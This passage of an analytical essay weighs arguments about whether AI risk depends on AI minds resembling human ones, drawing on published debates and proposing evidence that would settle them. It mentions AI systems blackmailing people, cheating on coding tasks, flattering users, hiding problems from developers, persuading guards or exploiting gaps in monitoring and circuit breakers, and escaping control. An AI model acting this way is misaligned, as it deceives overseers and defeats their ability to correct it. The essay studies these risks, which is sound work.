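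The convergence claim is about q, the probability that AI minds resemble ours, while the dependence claim is about the risk if they do (a) and the risk if they don't (b). Someone who thinks AI is dangerous only if it resembles us thinks b is close to zero, and someone who thinks it is dangerous only if it doesn't thinks a is close to zero. The total risk can't be lower than the smaller of a and b, so if they are 0.1 and 0.3, it is at least 0.1 whatever q is. The case for risk holds on either assumption if even the smaller number is too high to accept. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think b isn't zero, and the human record of abusing power is a reason to think a isn't, but neither is enough to estimate how large the numbers are.

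They also depend on what developers build. Carlsmith thinks even minor flaws in human-like motives could be a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals to the extreme, so a and b would both be high. Both might be low in an AI with limited ability and a firm habit of accepting correction. The choice between these designs could matter more than how human-like the AI is.

The estimated risk also depends on which kind of likeness q measures. Suppose it measures likeness of motives, with a and b still at 0.1 and 0.3. If an AI that learns mainly from human writing has a 70% chance of human-like motives, its risk is 0.16. If an AI that learns as a brain does has only a 20% chance, its risk is 0.26. With these numbers, evidence that AI had started to learn more like a brain would raise the estimated risk.

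Some precautions could lower a and b together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a fear that AI will gain power as its capabilities grow. They say that whether AI is humanlike "is irrelevant" to this worry, and they would rather limit AI's power than rely on its having good motives. For example, developers can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Likeness could still affect how well these limits work, because a humanlike AI might be better at persuading a guard to let it through, and an unfamiliar one might find a gap that nobody had considered.

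### Selective appeals to difference and likeness

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) complains that people who warn of catastrophe call AI "different" whenever someone offers a reassuring precedent. When told that societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. They accept no reassurance from the fact that neither humans nor chimpanzees relentlessly maximise anything, because they say a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to. AgentMa objects that one can always imagine an AI powerful enough to break the comparison, so no observation can count against the claim that AI is different, and thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%. The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though it has already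 ended and they have full archives to study, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable.

The complaint identifies a real bad habit, but it runs together difference from people and difference from past cases. A digital copy of a person would be very like us and quite unlike any earlier technology. Calling AI different is also a fair reply if one names the difference and others can check it. Enslaved people couldn't duplicate themselves in minutes, for instance, and software can. This doesn't prove that AI will escape control, but it is a definite reason why the precedent might not apply. "A smarter system would find a way" gives nobody anything to check. (The precedent isn't very reassuring in any case, since enslaved people did revolt, and in Haiti they won.)

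People who play down the danger choose their comparisons too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to Yudkowsky and Soares comparing AI training to natural selection. They prefer to compare it to a child's upbringing, because both directly change the network that produces behaviour. A person raised to think it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so as an adult. The similarity between training and upbringing is a good reason to prefer their comparison, but the comparison leaves out the social drives that Byrnes thinks make children want to adopt their culture's values.

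Barnett and colleagues also compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and to cars and planes, which became safer as engineers learned from failures. But Microsoft depends on employees who can refuse to help it. Cars and planes are also examples of technologies that succeeded, whereas people largely gave up on passenger airships after a series of disasters.

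The AI researcher Yann LeCun has found reassurance both in how AI differs from people and in how it resembles them. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his argument that the urge to dominate, which varies from person to person, is separate from intelligence. For example, the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. On this view, AI is safe because it lacks a human drive. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than us, and says "we will still be their boss". Human assistants accept a boss partly because they need a salary and a reference. The two arguments are compatible, but the second needs an explanation of what would replace those reasons in an AI.

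Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier technologies, whose effects took a long time to spread. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with those technologies. The objection is reasonable, because a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike any before it.

People who worry about AI risk don't always argue from differences between human and AI minds. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* suggests that thinking of AI as somewhat like a person may help the public see why it could be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* accepts that current systems seem much more human than early writers on risk expected.

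One commenter on *But AI is Different*, who claims to be an AI agent, points out that if nobody can predict an unprecedented system from general principles, as the essay argues, then a confident claim that AI will resemble past cases is as weak as a confident claim that it won't. Another commenter replies that it would be odd to decide whether AI will automate all mental work by noting that electricity and television did not, since it is much clearer how AI could do it. This second approach seems better, because a precedent is useful to the extent that whatever caused the earlier outcome is also present in the new case.

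### What should count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a friendly AI of secret malice to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. But we trust the coworker because we know from long experience that people very rarely poison their colleagues. Nobody has such experience of superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about whether our experience of people applies to it. Both sides expect ordinary friendliness from AI, so seeing it is weak evidence against secret malice.

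Better evidence would come from situations where an AI has gained new powers, could benefit from breaking its instructions and doesn't suspect a test. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if AI systems kept behaving well in many such situations, and Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if they often stopped behaving well.

Recognisably human misbehaviour should count against the idea that AI has strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident that they think fit their theory, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues rightly answer that people do all these things. But this evidence mainly raises q. It doesn't lower a, because blackmail is harmful whether or not we understand the motive. Harmful behaviour would better support the idea of strange motives if researchers examined the model's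 internal activity and still couldn't explain the behaviour as imitation of people.

Researchers can also test Byrnes's account of language models. If it is right, models should lie and cheat more as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities, even after developers fix the tasks that accidentally reward cheating. If dishonesty stayed level or fell, his warning about later language models would be weaker. It would not affect his warning about brain-like AI, because nobody has built one, so AgentMa's complaint has some force against that part of his case.

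Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems while AI is still only moderately powerful. This expectation would be more plausible if fixes kept working in each more capable generation, and less plausible if models learned to hide problems or improved too suddenly for anyone to test the new system.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they think human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records. We would see parity if both had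 reached the limit, but also if AI were on its way to surpassing people. A clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would count against the forecasting prediction. Testing the persuasion prediction requires studies in which people have something serious to lose, because they risk nothing by changing their minds in a conversation.
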